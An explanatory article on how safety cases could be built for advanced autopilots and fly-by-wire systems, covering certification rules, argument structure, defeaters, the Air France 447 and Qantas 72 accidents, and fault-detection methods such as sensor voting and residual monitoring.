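# Safety Cases for Advanced Flight Control Automation

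## Flight control automation and what a safety case is

Flight control automation is the equipment and software that steers an aircraft in place of the pilot, or that processes the pilot's inputs before they reach the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. Airliners rely on it for most of nearly every flight. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an advanced autopilot, the argument has to show that the system has accurate and timely information about the condition of its subsystems, that pilots understand what it can and cannot do, and that it flies at least as safely as a competent pilot. Flight control automation and safety cases developed largely separately. The offshore, nuclear and rail industries came to depend on safety cases, while airliner autopilots were approved under rules that never required them.

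### Autopilots, fly-by-wire and modes

An aircraft rolls, pitches and turns when hinged surfaces on its wings and tail move. An autopilot moves those surfaces to reach or keep a target the pilot has chosen, such as an altitude, a heading or a route. Sensors measure what the aircraft is doing, a computer compares the measurement with the target, and actuators (motors or hydraulic jacks) move the surfaces to reduce the difference. This loop repeats many times a second. An autothrottle controls engine thrust in the same way.

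On older aircraft, cables and hydraulic linkages carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick or wheel produces an electrical signal, and computers work out how far each surface should move. They do this even when the autopilot is off, so a pilot flying by hand is still flying through software. Many fly-by-wire aircraft also have envelope protection, which is software that limits or resists commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. For example, if a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the software can stop the nose from rising to the angle at which the wing stalls (abruptly loses lift).

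All of this equipment has modes, which are distinct ways of behaving. Garmin's manual *Basic Autopilot Operation* gives a simple example. If the pilot engages the autopilot while the flight director (the display that cues the pilot where to point the aircraft) is off, the autopilot holds the aircraft's current attitude. If the flight director is already on, the same button press makes the aircraft pitch and roll to follow its guidance. The pilot has to read the display to know which to expect.

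A pilot normally takes control back from the autopilot by pressing a button. The US rule for airliners, reproduced in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires a quick disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent. Later paragraphs of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, require a light and a sound after the autopilot disconnects. They also require a display of the current mode, and the position of a selector switch does not count as one. They forbid designs in which physically overpowering the autopilot creates a hazard. The autopilot can also disconnect on its own, typically because its sensors disagree or too many have failed.

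The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now classifies automation by what it leaves for the pilot to do. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies individual tasks, not whole aircraft. Assistive automation helps with a task that the pilot still performs. Supervised automation, such as a conventional autopilot, performs the task while the pilot watches, ready to step in. Alternative automation needs no watching while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task when it doesn't. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task, so it has to behave properly in every condition.

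### How regulators approve airliner systems

To get approval, the manufacturer starts by listing the ways each function could fail. It then ranks every resulting "failure condition" by severity and shows that the more severe ones are correspondingly rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance on this process, defines five severity classes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
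|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

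The regulations call the last of these levels "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the failure to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, so at a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, any one catastrophic failure would be expected to occur 0.06 times.

The figure comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in 10 million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that no more than a hundred failure conditions could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share of the one in 10 million, which is one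 in a billion. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

A second requirement is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. A catastrophe must therefore require a combination of failures, whose probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. For example, if a backup has a one in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, the main system may fail no more than about once in a million hours, which keeps the combined probability to one in a billion per hour. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a rule issued in August 2024, standardized these criteria across airliner systems, including flight controls.

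Such figures suit parts that wear out or break. Software does neither. An error in a program is there from the day someone writes it, and it takes effect whenever the right inputs arrive. Testing every case is no answer either, since in a highly integrated system engineers may be unable even to list all the states. Regulators therefore accept "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Three pieces of work carry most of the load:

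- SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including checks that the requirements are right and that the design meets them.
- DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers the software, with 71 objectives for the most critical programs.
- The system safety assessment is the manufacturer's own analysis, which sets the finished design against the severity and probability targets.

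### Claims, arguments and evidence

A manufacturer that has done all this has a great deal of evidence, and a safety case adds the reasoning that connects it to a conclusion. It has a claim (what its author asserts), evidence (tests, analyses and records) and an argument (why the evidence supports the claim). The claim is always about a particular use and setting, so an autopilot that is safe for cruise may not be safe for landing in fog. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares the argument to a lawyer's speech to a jury, which will not acquit just because it has been shown exhibits. Unlike a defendant, who is presumed innocent, an aircraft is not presumed safe, so the safety case has to show that it is.

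Large safety cases are hard to follow as text, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, breaks a top claim into subclaims until evidence supports each one. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) describes its basic shapes. A made-up example might use them as follows.

| Box | Shape | Content |
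|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | Either pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time in flight |
| Argument | Parallelogram | Each pilot has a separate button, so show that each button works |
| Evidence | Circle | Test records for both buttons |

A full diagram would put a rectangle for each button between the parallelogram and the circle. Even this small version shows where an argument can break. Suppose an engineer discovers that the wires from both buttons run through one connector. The test records are as true as before, but a single loose plug could now disable both buttons, and the claim no longer follows. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, makes the general point that the steps in these arguments give strong support and never amount to proof. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, for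 arguments about safety or any other property.)

Rushby also gives an example of a standard that leaves out its argument. DO-178C specifies what developers must produce but does not explain why producing it makes software safe. Rushby reconstructs the purpose of its section on reviewing high-level software requirements as a claim that those requirements correctly represent what the wider system needs. The claim rests on two subclaims, that nothing is missing or wrong and that nothing is there without a reason. Two kinds of objective in the section match these subclaims, but five more do not, including the objective that each requirement be verifiable. Rushby suggests that some of these five support the claim indirectly, by raising confidence that the reviewers could do the main checks properly. That reading is plausible, but readers of the standard have to work it out for themselves.

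*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA by Honeywell and the research institute SRI, describes the same gap as an "implicit" assurance case built into DO-178C. The study acknowledges that the standard has worked. Rushby agrees, noting in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty system requirements that the software then carried out. But nobody quite knows which of the prescribed activities produce this good record. That hardly matters while new systems resemble old ones. When a developer wants to use a new technique, however, the developer must give a rationale showing that it meets DO-178C's objectives, and the standard states no rationale to compare it with.

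### The pilot as the backup

Alves and colleagues found that approval has relied on a second unstated premise, that disconnecting the automation and giving control to the pilot is safe. This premise is probably the more important of the two for autopilots. If the autopilot makes an error or reaches its limits, the pilot takes over, and the hazard analysis mostly ends there.

Where a design relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the FAA says the manufacturer should verify that the aircraft gives the indication, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time. But the agency does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the indication is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew always takes the corrective action, even though it accounts for hardware failures with probabilities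 as low as one in a billion.

Alves and colleagues cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as evidence against the premise. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed, at cruising altitude, where the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is narrow. The recommended response was to hold pitch and thrust constant. The crew instead let the aircraft climb and stall, and all 228 people on board died. One accident cannot establish how often handovers go wrong, and pilots also rescue flights from failures that no designer foresaw, which the FAA calls the resilience they bring to the system. The FAA nonetheless concedes in its framework that traditional methods of assessing failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance.

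In a reduced-crew operation, where automation takes over duties that two pilots now share, the one remaining pilot may be busy with a cockpit fire when the autopilot switches itself off. Alves and colleagues therefore expect a shift from "fail-stop" designs, which may switch themselves off after a fault, to "fail-operational" ones, which must keep working. They also point out that analysts often calculate the risk of a critical failure over only a few minutes, such as during a landing. A unit that fails once in 100,000 hours has a one in 2 million chance of failing during a three-minute landing. If the aircraft needs the unit throughout a ten-hour flight, the chance is one in 10,000, which is 200 times higher.

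### Where the rules require a safety case

British military aviation has the firmest requirement for safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *Air System Safety Cases* requires one for every aircraft that is on the UK military register or destined for it. Each safety case must have a single named owner at any time and a formal review at least once a year. Drones in the lowest-risk categories are exempt, but those in the higher "Specific S2" and "Certified" categories need a safety case. In the United States, Denney and colleagues reported in 2011 that interim FAA guidance on drones treated a safety case as an alternative way to meet the requirements for approval to operate. They also built part of a safety case for a NASA research drone.

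The British rule reflects a wider change in how the country regulates hazardous activities. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry led to regulations that required offshore operators to argue that their own installations were safe. But requiring a safety case does not guarantee a good one. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, and in the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases of the period as "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". The Military Aviation Authority now tells authors to put the argument first and use the evidence to support it.

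Ordinary airliner certification has no such requirement. The manufacturer, the maintenance organization and the airline each make a separate case for their own part, and the Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying happens in a stable, well-understood setting. It works less well for advanced automation, because pilots' understanding of a system depends on both the manufacturer's design and the airline's training, and no single party has to make a case for the two together. A manufacturer is still free to try, since the FAA describes its guidance as one acceptable means of showing compliance and will consider others. Alves and colleagues recommend basing the certification of increasingly autonomous systems on explicit assurance cases.

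## The overall argument and how its parts depend on each other

A safety case for an advanced autopilot starts from one claim about the whole aircraft. Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns* gives the usual form of such a claim, that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a specified context". For an autopilot, the context includes the type of aircraft, the phases of flight, the weather, and the number of pilots and their training. Claims 2, 3 and 4 in the following breakdown support claim 1, and each has its own subclaims.

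| No. | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft with this automation is acceptably safe in its stated operating context |
| 2 | The control system has accurate and timely status information |
| 2.1 | It registers every fault that matters to safe control |
| 2.2 | It registers each fault while there is still time to respond |
| 2.3 | It rarely reports faults that do not exist |
| 3 | Pilots understand what the automation can and cannot do |
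| 3.1 | Displays and alerts show the current mode and any lost capability |
| 3.2 | Pilots know from training what each mode and each loss means for them |
| 3.3 | Pilots can recognize the situation and act in time under a realistic workload |
| 4 | The automation flies at least as safely as a competent pilot in the same conditions |
| 4.1 | This holds when every subsystem is healthy |
| 4.2 | This holds after failures that the aircraft is meant to survive |
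| 4.3 | The aircraft stays safe while control passes between automation and pilot |

This argument combines several published works and is not a real safety case from one manufacturer. The claim about status information comes from *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007), a University of York outline that includes goals for detecting changes in an aircraft's condition quickly and accurately. The claim about pilots draws on Alves and colleagues, who expect closer teamwork between pilots and automation to cause more mode confusion (a pilot's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing) unless designers specify who does what.

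The comparison with a competent pilot also comes from Alves and colleagues, who call "at least as good as a human" a plausible goal for autonomous systems in unpredictable environments. They would apply this goal only to the more autonomous functions and hold conventional aircraft systems to today's standard or better, so a manufacturer could not use a human-level autopilot to excuse a less reliable flight control computer. The split between healthy and failed subsystems follows *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction*, Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly's account of a safety case for a fly-by-wire helicopter.

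### How the claims depend on each other

The displays cannot show pilots a fault that the control system has missed, so everything in claim 3 about failures depends on claim 2. If the system takes ten seconds to register a fault, pilots learn of it at least ten seconds late, and a simulator trial that alerts them as soon as the fault occurs will overstate how well they cope.

The performance claim has a similar weakness. A thousand good landings with healthy sensors are evidence only about landings in that condition. After a failure, the automation may switch to a mode that those landings did not test, with different control rules and fewer protections. If the system does not detect the failure, it may stay in a mode that no longer suits the aircraft. The manufacturer has to test the failed states separately, including the time before the system detects the failure.

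Performance also depends on the pilots whenever the design relies on them to take over. Pilots can sometimes make up for poor status information, for example by noticing an implausible airspeed reading that the computers have accepted. But a safety case can take credit for this only if there is evidence that pilots do it reliably.

These links matter most when the automation and the pilot serve as backups for each other. Suppose the automation mishandles a certain failure one time in 1,000, and pilots fail to catch the mistake one time in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, both happen once in a million failures. If a single false reading misleads both the automation and the pilot, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Alves and colleagues describe a method for calculating confidence in a safety case that assumes separate claims are independent. An analyst would have to check that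 assumption before applying the method to this argument.

A designer can make the controller's performance depend less on detecting faults. Alexander and colleagues allow for a controller that responds to how the aircraft is actually flying, without working out what has failed. The pilots would still need to know what had failed, if only to decide where to land.

### An autopilot that loses airspeed data in cruise

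The loss of airspeed data shows how these claims work together. An aircraft calculates its airspeed from air pressure measured by external probes, and a probe blocked by ice can give a false reading rather than none. The system compares several probes and registers a fault when their readings differ, but probes that ice up together may all give the same wrong reading. Because one cloud can block every probe, reliability figures for individual probes are weak evidence for claim 2. Better evidence would include tests of the whole set in ice crystals, with a record of how long the system took to detect the fault.

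On Air France flight 447, the system detected the problem, but the pilots did not understand what was happening. Alves and colleagues report that the autothrottle had already locked the thrust automatically, but the pilot flying misread the situation and disabled it. The recommended procedure is to hold pitch and thrust constant, so the pilot undid the half that the automation was already doing. To support claim 3, a manufacturer would need to show that surprised pilots, in cloud and turbulence, recognize that they have lost airspeed data and know what the automation is still doing.

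Claim 4 depends on what the automation does next. If it disconnects, the manufacturer has to show that handing control to the pilot at that moment is safe. Alves and colleagues suggest that a future autopilot could instead offer to keep the aircraft straight and level while the pilot looks for the cause. It could estimate airspeed from the last good readings and satellite measurements of ground speed, and fall back on fixed pitch and thrust settings. Air traffic control would treat the flight as an emergency, and the automation would aim to land as soon as possible.

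Nobody can guarantee that the automation can fly safely in cloud without airspeed data, because the speed margin in cruise is narrow. Alves and colleagues would accept weaker evidence for such emergencies, but would still require developers to search thoroughly for anything they had overlooked. A competent human pilot in the same cloud would have no airspeed data either, so the automation could meet that benchmark even if nobody could call the flight safe.

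Alves and colleagues acknowledge two risks of a lower standard for emergencies. Developers might use that standard to avoid strong evidence requirements for conditions that are difficult but foreseeable. The automation might also enter its emergency mode when nothing is wrong, so the false alarm rate (claim 2.3) is part of the case for performance.

### York's outline for adaptive flight control

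Alexander and colleagues wrote their outline for NASA, mainly with unmanned aircraft in mind. It concerns adaptive controllers, whose behaviour in flight cannot be predicted from just their initial design, inputs and known failures. One example is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that keeps learning in flight to compensate for a damaged wing. A developer could prove that the software running the network meets every objective of the aviation software standard and still not know what the network has learned to do. The outline therefore relies mainly on evidence of how the finished system behaves, supported by evidence that the developers followed a good process.

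The outline divides an aircraft's behaviour into three regions: normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. An aircraft with a badly damaged wing might be in the unsafe region with a conventional controller and in the abnormal but safe region with an adaptive one. Alexander and colleagues assume that conventional controllers can already produce safe, normal flight, so the main value of adaptation is to shrink the unsafe region. They also assume that some damage is too severe for any control system to handle. An ideal controller would keep the aircraft flying up to that limit.

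A developer can then argue for the adaptive system in either of two ways.

| Top-level strategy | Subgoals |
|---|---|
| At least as safe as a conventional system | It behaves the same as the conventional system in normal flight |
| | It behaves the same wherever the conventional system is abnormal but safe |
| | It is safe in some situations where the conventional system is unsafe |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | It provides safe behaviour where the conventional system is unsafe |
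| | Only adaptive techniques can provide this benefit |
| | Reducing the risk further would cost more than it gained |
| | The remaining risk is tolerable |

"The same" here means close enough that any difference does not materially affect safe flight. The "at least as safe" strategy also rests on the assumption that behaviour meant for emergencies cannot add risk in ordinary flight. Alexander and colleagues wonder whether this should be a goal with its own evidence. It probably should, because aircraft spend nearly all their time undamaged, so even a very rare mistake in normal flight can cancel the benefit. Suppose damage that a conventional controller cannot handle occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and an adaptive controller saves half of those aircraft. It then prevents one loss every 20 million hours. If its emergency behaviour also starts by mistake and destroys a healthy aircraft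 more often than that, the controller causes more losses than it prevents.

"As low as reasonably practicable" is a British legal test that normally requires people to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. For simplicity, the outline compares cost and benefit directly. None of the outline's four subgoals explicitly says that normal flight must be no riskier than before. The authors regard that condition as implicit in the cost subgoal, but the outline also says that adaptation should bring its benefit "without any increase in risk". A developer who chose this strategy would do better to state the condition explicitly.

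Under these strategies, the outline has goals for validating the controller, monitoring it, detecting changes in the aircraft's condition, and adapting in flight or beforehand. It has no equivalent of claim 3, which concerns the pilot's understanding, because there is no pilot on board. The outline uses a conventional control system as its baseline, which is easier to test against than a person. Alexander and colleagues warn that comparing unmanned and piloted aircraft could involve "considerable difficulty in characterising human behaviour".

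The York researchers also call their proposals tentative. Engineers usually derive safety case patterns (reusable pieces of argument) from arguments that have already worked, but no safety cases existed for adaptive flight control, so the researchers worked from first principles. They thought it highly improbable that every pattern would last, and they did not try to join the patterns into one complete argument.

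A second phase of the project, completed in October 2007, produced ten patterns, which *Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2015) lists by name. They still include the "at least as safe" argument, along with a "risk acceptance" argument, separate patterns for improved safety and maintained safety, and others for arguing that adaptations are safe and for determining which are unsafe.

The argument a developer can make depends on whether adaptation improves safety or only maintains it. In *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software*, a 2011 paper that builds on the York work, Hauge and Stølen point out that a developer who adds adaptation to improve performance cannot argue that it improves safety. Their example is a "trusted backup" design, in which a conventional controller takes over if a monitor finds the adaptive one behaving oddly. The developer could argue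 either that the risk is acceptable or that the adaptive controller is suitably constrained, without claiming a safety benefit.

### A safety case for a fly-by-wire helicopter

In 2003, Westland Helicopters faced a more conventional version of the problem in its HEAT/ACT project, which set out to replace the mechanical flight controls of a Merlin helicopter with a fly-by-wire system. Engineers would remove the mechanical linkages and two of the three hydraulic systems, fit electrically driven actuators to the main and tail rotors, and add two flight control computers and another generator. Chinneck and colleagues describe the project's preliminary safety case, which set out the whole argument before most of the evidence existed, while the design was still cheap to change.

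The top claim was that the system, once fitted to a Merlin, would be acceptably safe for operational use. The team argued separately for the system and for its integration into the aircraft. For the system, they argued in one branch that the engineers had controlled every identified hazard, and in another that the engineers had followed the required standards. The team also took from earlier work the principle that a modified aircraft can be safe only if its unmodified parts were already acceptably safe. The same condition applies to a new autopilot on an old airframe. If the existing airspeed probes are unreliable, good new software does not make claim 1 true.

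GSN helped most with speed and review. The main author began in mid-April and soon got stuck. In mid-May, colleagues brought in patterns and published safety cases, and within two weeks the document grew from eight basic diagrams to 26 fuller ones. The team presented all 26 pages to the Ministry of Defence in 30 minutes. The diagrams also made it easy to see what had changed since the previous review and to show suppliers what evidence they must provide.

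The difficulties were mostly in the details of the argument:

- Patterns worked well for the top levels but gave little help lower down, where general claims have to meet particular test results. Real safety cases were more useful there.
- Diagrams could mislead. One showed safety after a single failure to the left of safety in failure-free conditions, and a reviewer took the failure case to be the more important, although GSN gives no meaning to the order.
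- Evidence about the product did not always prove that the team had followed the process. Engineers keep updating a hazard log (the running record of known hazards), so the final version can hide early work. One of the authors had reviewed another project that offered its final log as proof of the process, when nobody could any longer judge how good the early work had been.
- Suppliers' evidence would not fit under one heading per supplier. The team had to work out the best argument first and then ask each supplier for the pieces it could provide.

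The last of these matters for claim 3, whose evidence is split between the manufacturer and the airline. The claim about pilots' understanding should come first, and each organization should then agree on what it will contribute.

Chinneck and colleagues were very pleased with GSN, but two of the three worked at York, where it was developed. Their evidence is about how quickly people could write and review the argument. Nobody could check whether the argument was right, because the project had yet to build and test the hardware. Chinneck and colleagues also do not discuss how pilots would come to understand the new controls.

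### The danger of collecting only favourable evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people whose job is to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they would find more problems by trying to show it is unsafe. Similarly, the official review of the Nimrod loss reported that those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

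The structure of the argument does not prevent selective reporting. A team could support every line under claims 2, 3 and 4 with true, favourable test results and leave out a simulator session in which half the crews misread the display. A tidy GSN diagram might even make the omission harder to notice, because it looks complete.

Supporters of safety cases reply that authors should look for defeaters as deliberately as they look for evidence. Alves and colleagues consider an argument complete only when its authors cannot imagine any new information that would change their minds. They also want someone to argue against each safety case before anyone accepts it. When the environment is too unpredictable for a safety case's authors to think of everything, Alves and colleagues suggest adding a claim that acknowledges unknown defeaters. The claim would have no supporting evidence, so reviewers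 would see the gap.

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) try to make the search for defeaters more systematic. They reviewed two decades of publications and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories. Their examples concern small drones. Applying the categories to the autopilot that loses airspeed data might produce doubts like these.

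| Category | What is wrong | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The conclusion does not follow | Each probe works, so the set of probes must work |
| Context | Real conditions differ from those assumed | The aircraft meets denser ice crystals than the tests used |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete | Pilots in the simulator knew that the airspeed would fail |
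| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong or unclear | The alert has to report the disconnection but not its cause |
| Structure | The design has a built-in weakness | One electrical fault disables the heaters on every probe |
| Adversarial | Someone interferes on purpose | An attacker falsifies the satellite signals used to estimate speed |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is missing, or events vary at random | Nobody knows how often all the probes ice up together |

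A list like this helps because the defeaters affect the argument in different ways. The evidence for claim 3.3 is weaker because the simulator pilots knew what was coming, but better trials could strengthen it. The shared heater fault makes part of the argument false until someone changes the design.

Gohar and colleagues based the taxonomy on only six usable safety arguments, found in ten papers, because few safety cases are public. Many of the other papers they found included part of a safety case but no defeaters, which lends some support to the critics. Some categories overlap, and the authors warn that a fixed list could discourage people from thinking of anything new. They tried the taxonomy on one new safety case, for a system that authorizes drone flights, and left tests with practising engineers to future work. So there is a reasonable method for finding defeaters, but this work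 does not show that teams who use it catch more errors than teams who don't.

Finding defeaters is also slow. According to Gohar and colleagues, studies in 2024 had some success using large language models to suggest them, but the models covered only certain types of defeater and sometimes made things up.

If the developer chooses both the doubts and the answers, the safety case gets longer but stays biased. An outside reviewer with the time and standing to object is a better safeguard, though not a certain one. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and the official review criticized the adviser too. Approval without a safety case is open to the same bias. Engineers working through a checklist can favour convenient tests, and without a written argument it is harder for anyone else to spot what is missing. The risk of bias is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust a safety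 case that nobody has challenged than to do without one.

The search must also continue after approval. Kelly and McDermid note in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that new evidence, design changes and new regulations can all challenge a safety case while a system is in service, and that its owners have to trace each challenge through the original argument. If airlines reported that probes were icing up together, the owner of the autopilot's safety case would start with claim 2.1, then check the alerts in claim 3.1 and the performance after failures in claim 4.2. Adaptive controllers can create new doubts without any change to their design, so their safety cases would have to be updated as their behaviour changes. York's case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, concludes that assessing risk only before deployment is "clearly invalid" for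 systems that can change their behaviour in operation.

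## How a control system finds out what has failed

Under claim 2 of the argument, an advanced autopilot needs accurate and timely status information, which is the control system's record of the condition of its own equipment. The system has to infer much of this. For example, an actuator that has lost hydraulic pressure may look normal until it has to move.

| Item | What the status information must cover | What an error can lead to |
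|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Whether each reading is valid | The system steers by a false speed or angle |
| Actuators | Where each control surface is, and how far and how fast the system can still move it (its authority) | The system relies on a movement the aircraft cannot make |
| Computers | Whether each one is calculating correctly | A faulty computer keeps control, or a healthy one loses it |
| Electrical and hydraulic power | Which supplies work and what each one drives | One lost supply looks like several unrelated failures |
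| Mode | Which control rules and protections are active | A protection acts at the wrong time or is missing when needed |

Large aircraft carry several of each important part, partly so that the control system can check one against another. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the Airbus A330, which has three primary flight control computers, two secondary ones and three air data units. The air data units supply airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The A330 looks for faults by comparing duplicate parts, running built-in tests, and comparing measurements with calculated values.

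### Comparing and voting

If two sensors disagree, a computer can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. With three, it can treat the odd one out as faulty. The A330's primary computers do this in four steps:

1. Each air data unit labels its own data as valid or invalid, and the computers ignore anything with an invalid label.
2. The computers find the median (the middle value) of the three readings.
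3. They measure how far each reading is from the median.
4. If a reading stays too far away for too long, they reject its source for the rest of the flight. The crew gets no message about this.

For angle of attack, the computers repeat the comparison 25 times a second, and "too long" means more than one second. For most other measurements, they also use the median to fly the aircraft, so one wild reading does no harm even before they reject it. If the three readings are 2.1, 2.3 and 9.0 degrees, for example, the median is 2.3 degrees, but the average is about 4.5, which is wrong.

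The computers check their own work in a similar way. Each one has a command channel, which calculates where the control surfaces should go, and a monitor channel with its own processor and power supply, which repeats the calculation. If the results differ by too much for too long, another computer takes over. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so the same coding mistake is unlikely to appear in both. But both teams worked from the same specification, so if it is wrong, both channels will calculate the same wrong answer.

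Voting relies on most channels being right, but a common cause can make most of them wrong. Ice did this to the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447. Sensor placement can also cause it. The A330 has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the correct one. This happened in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which has the same flight control system as the A330.

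Voting also misses errors below the threshold, so it catches a slow drift only once the drift has grown large enough. It works less well after one of three sensors has failed, because comparing the remaining two can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. A function that reads only one sensor, as one on the original Boeing 737 MAX did, has no other reading to compare it with.

### Built-in tests

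A built-in test is a check that a piece of equipment runs on itself. A computer might write a known pattern into its memory and read it back, or recalculate a checksum (a number derived from stored data, which changes if the data change). Many computers also have a watchdog timer, which triggers a restart if the program stops responding.

Some of these checks guard against single event upsets, in which a high-energy particle from a cosmic ray flips a single bit of data. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how the Airbus A380's landing gear software kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software detected the mismatch and restored the value from another. An upset can also make a healthy unit fail a test, so industry guidance suggests repeating a failed test to confirm the failure.

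Built-in tests find only the kinds of fault their designers anticipated, and they can miss a fault that comes and goes. In the Qantas flight 72 accident, the faulty air data unit had tests for almost every potential problem, but none for the one that occurred. The unit worked normally after a restart. It had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier. Under the airline's procedures, a unit that passed its tests generally stayed on the aircraft, and the ATSB found those procedures consistent with normal industry practice.

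Regular testing matters most for backups, because a backup that isn't in use can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and mechanics test it every 200 hours. On average, 100 hours have passed since the last test, so the chance that the backup has already failed at any given moment is about one in 1,000. If mechanics test it only every 2,000 hours, the chance rises to about one in 100, and the main system has to be ten times as reliable to compensate. The test also has to exercise the whole backup, because testing only the standby computer would not detect a stuck valve in the hydraulic line that the computer would use.

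### Comparing measurements with a model

A residual is the gap between a measured value and the value that a model predicts. The method works like this:

1. A model takes the commands and the flight conditions and predicts what a healthy aircraft would do.
2. The computer subtracts the prediction from the measurement.
3. If the gap stays larger than the model's normal error, the computer registers a fault.
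4. The computer compares several residuals to work out which part is responsible.

For example, suppose the computer orders the elevator (the surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down) to move by 5 degrees. A healthy elevator moves at 20 degrees per second, so it should get there in a quarter of a second. If it has moved only 2 degrees after half a second, the residual is 3 degrees, and the actuator is probably slow or stuck. If the elevator arrives on time but the nose does not move as predicted, the tail may be damaged or the pitch sensor may be wrong. The A330 uses a simple version of this method, in which the monitor channel calculates where the elevator should be and compares that with its actual position.

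Residuals can reveal a common-cause fault that voting misses. If all the airspeed probes ice up together, their readings may agree with each other but not with the airspeed predicted from the engine thrust, the aircraft's attitude and its speed over the ground. This works only if the prediction does not depend on the probes.

The method depends on the accuracy of the model. Turbulence, ice on the wings or a wrong figure for the aircraft's weight can all produce a residual on a healthy aircraft, so engineers must set the threshold high enough to allow for them, and smaller faults then go unnoticed. The control system can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If an elevator loses a tenth of its effect, the system moves it a little further and the aircraft responds much as before. The loss may become obvious only when the elevator reaches the end of its travel, perhaps in an emergency. Similarly,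 an actuator that jams in the position needed for cruise produces no residual until the aircraft has to manoeuvre.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A fault detector's accuracy depends on how often it fails to report a fault (a missed detection) and how often it reports a fault that does not exist (a false alarm). A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a fault has a probability of one in 100,000 per flight hour. A detector catches 99% of these faults and raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours. In a million flight hours, about ten faults will occur. On average, the detector will catch 9.9 of them and raise 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be true.

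That figure is low, even though the detector is 99% reliable, because the aircraft spends almost all of its time without the fault, so there are far more opportunities for false alarms than for true ones. Catching every fault would barely help, since only ten alarms out of 110 would then be true, so the detector has to raise fewer false alarms. If every alarm moves the aircraft into a mode with fewer protections, about ten out of 11 of those changes are unnecessary.

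The detector misses 1% of faults, or one per 10 million flight hours. If a missed fault would have hazardous effects, that rate just meets the FAA's target. If it would be catastrophic, the rate is 100 times too high, and the detector would have to catch 99.99% of faults to meet the target. The separate rule against catastrophic single failures would also apply.

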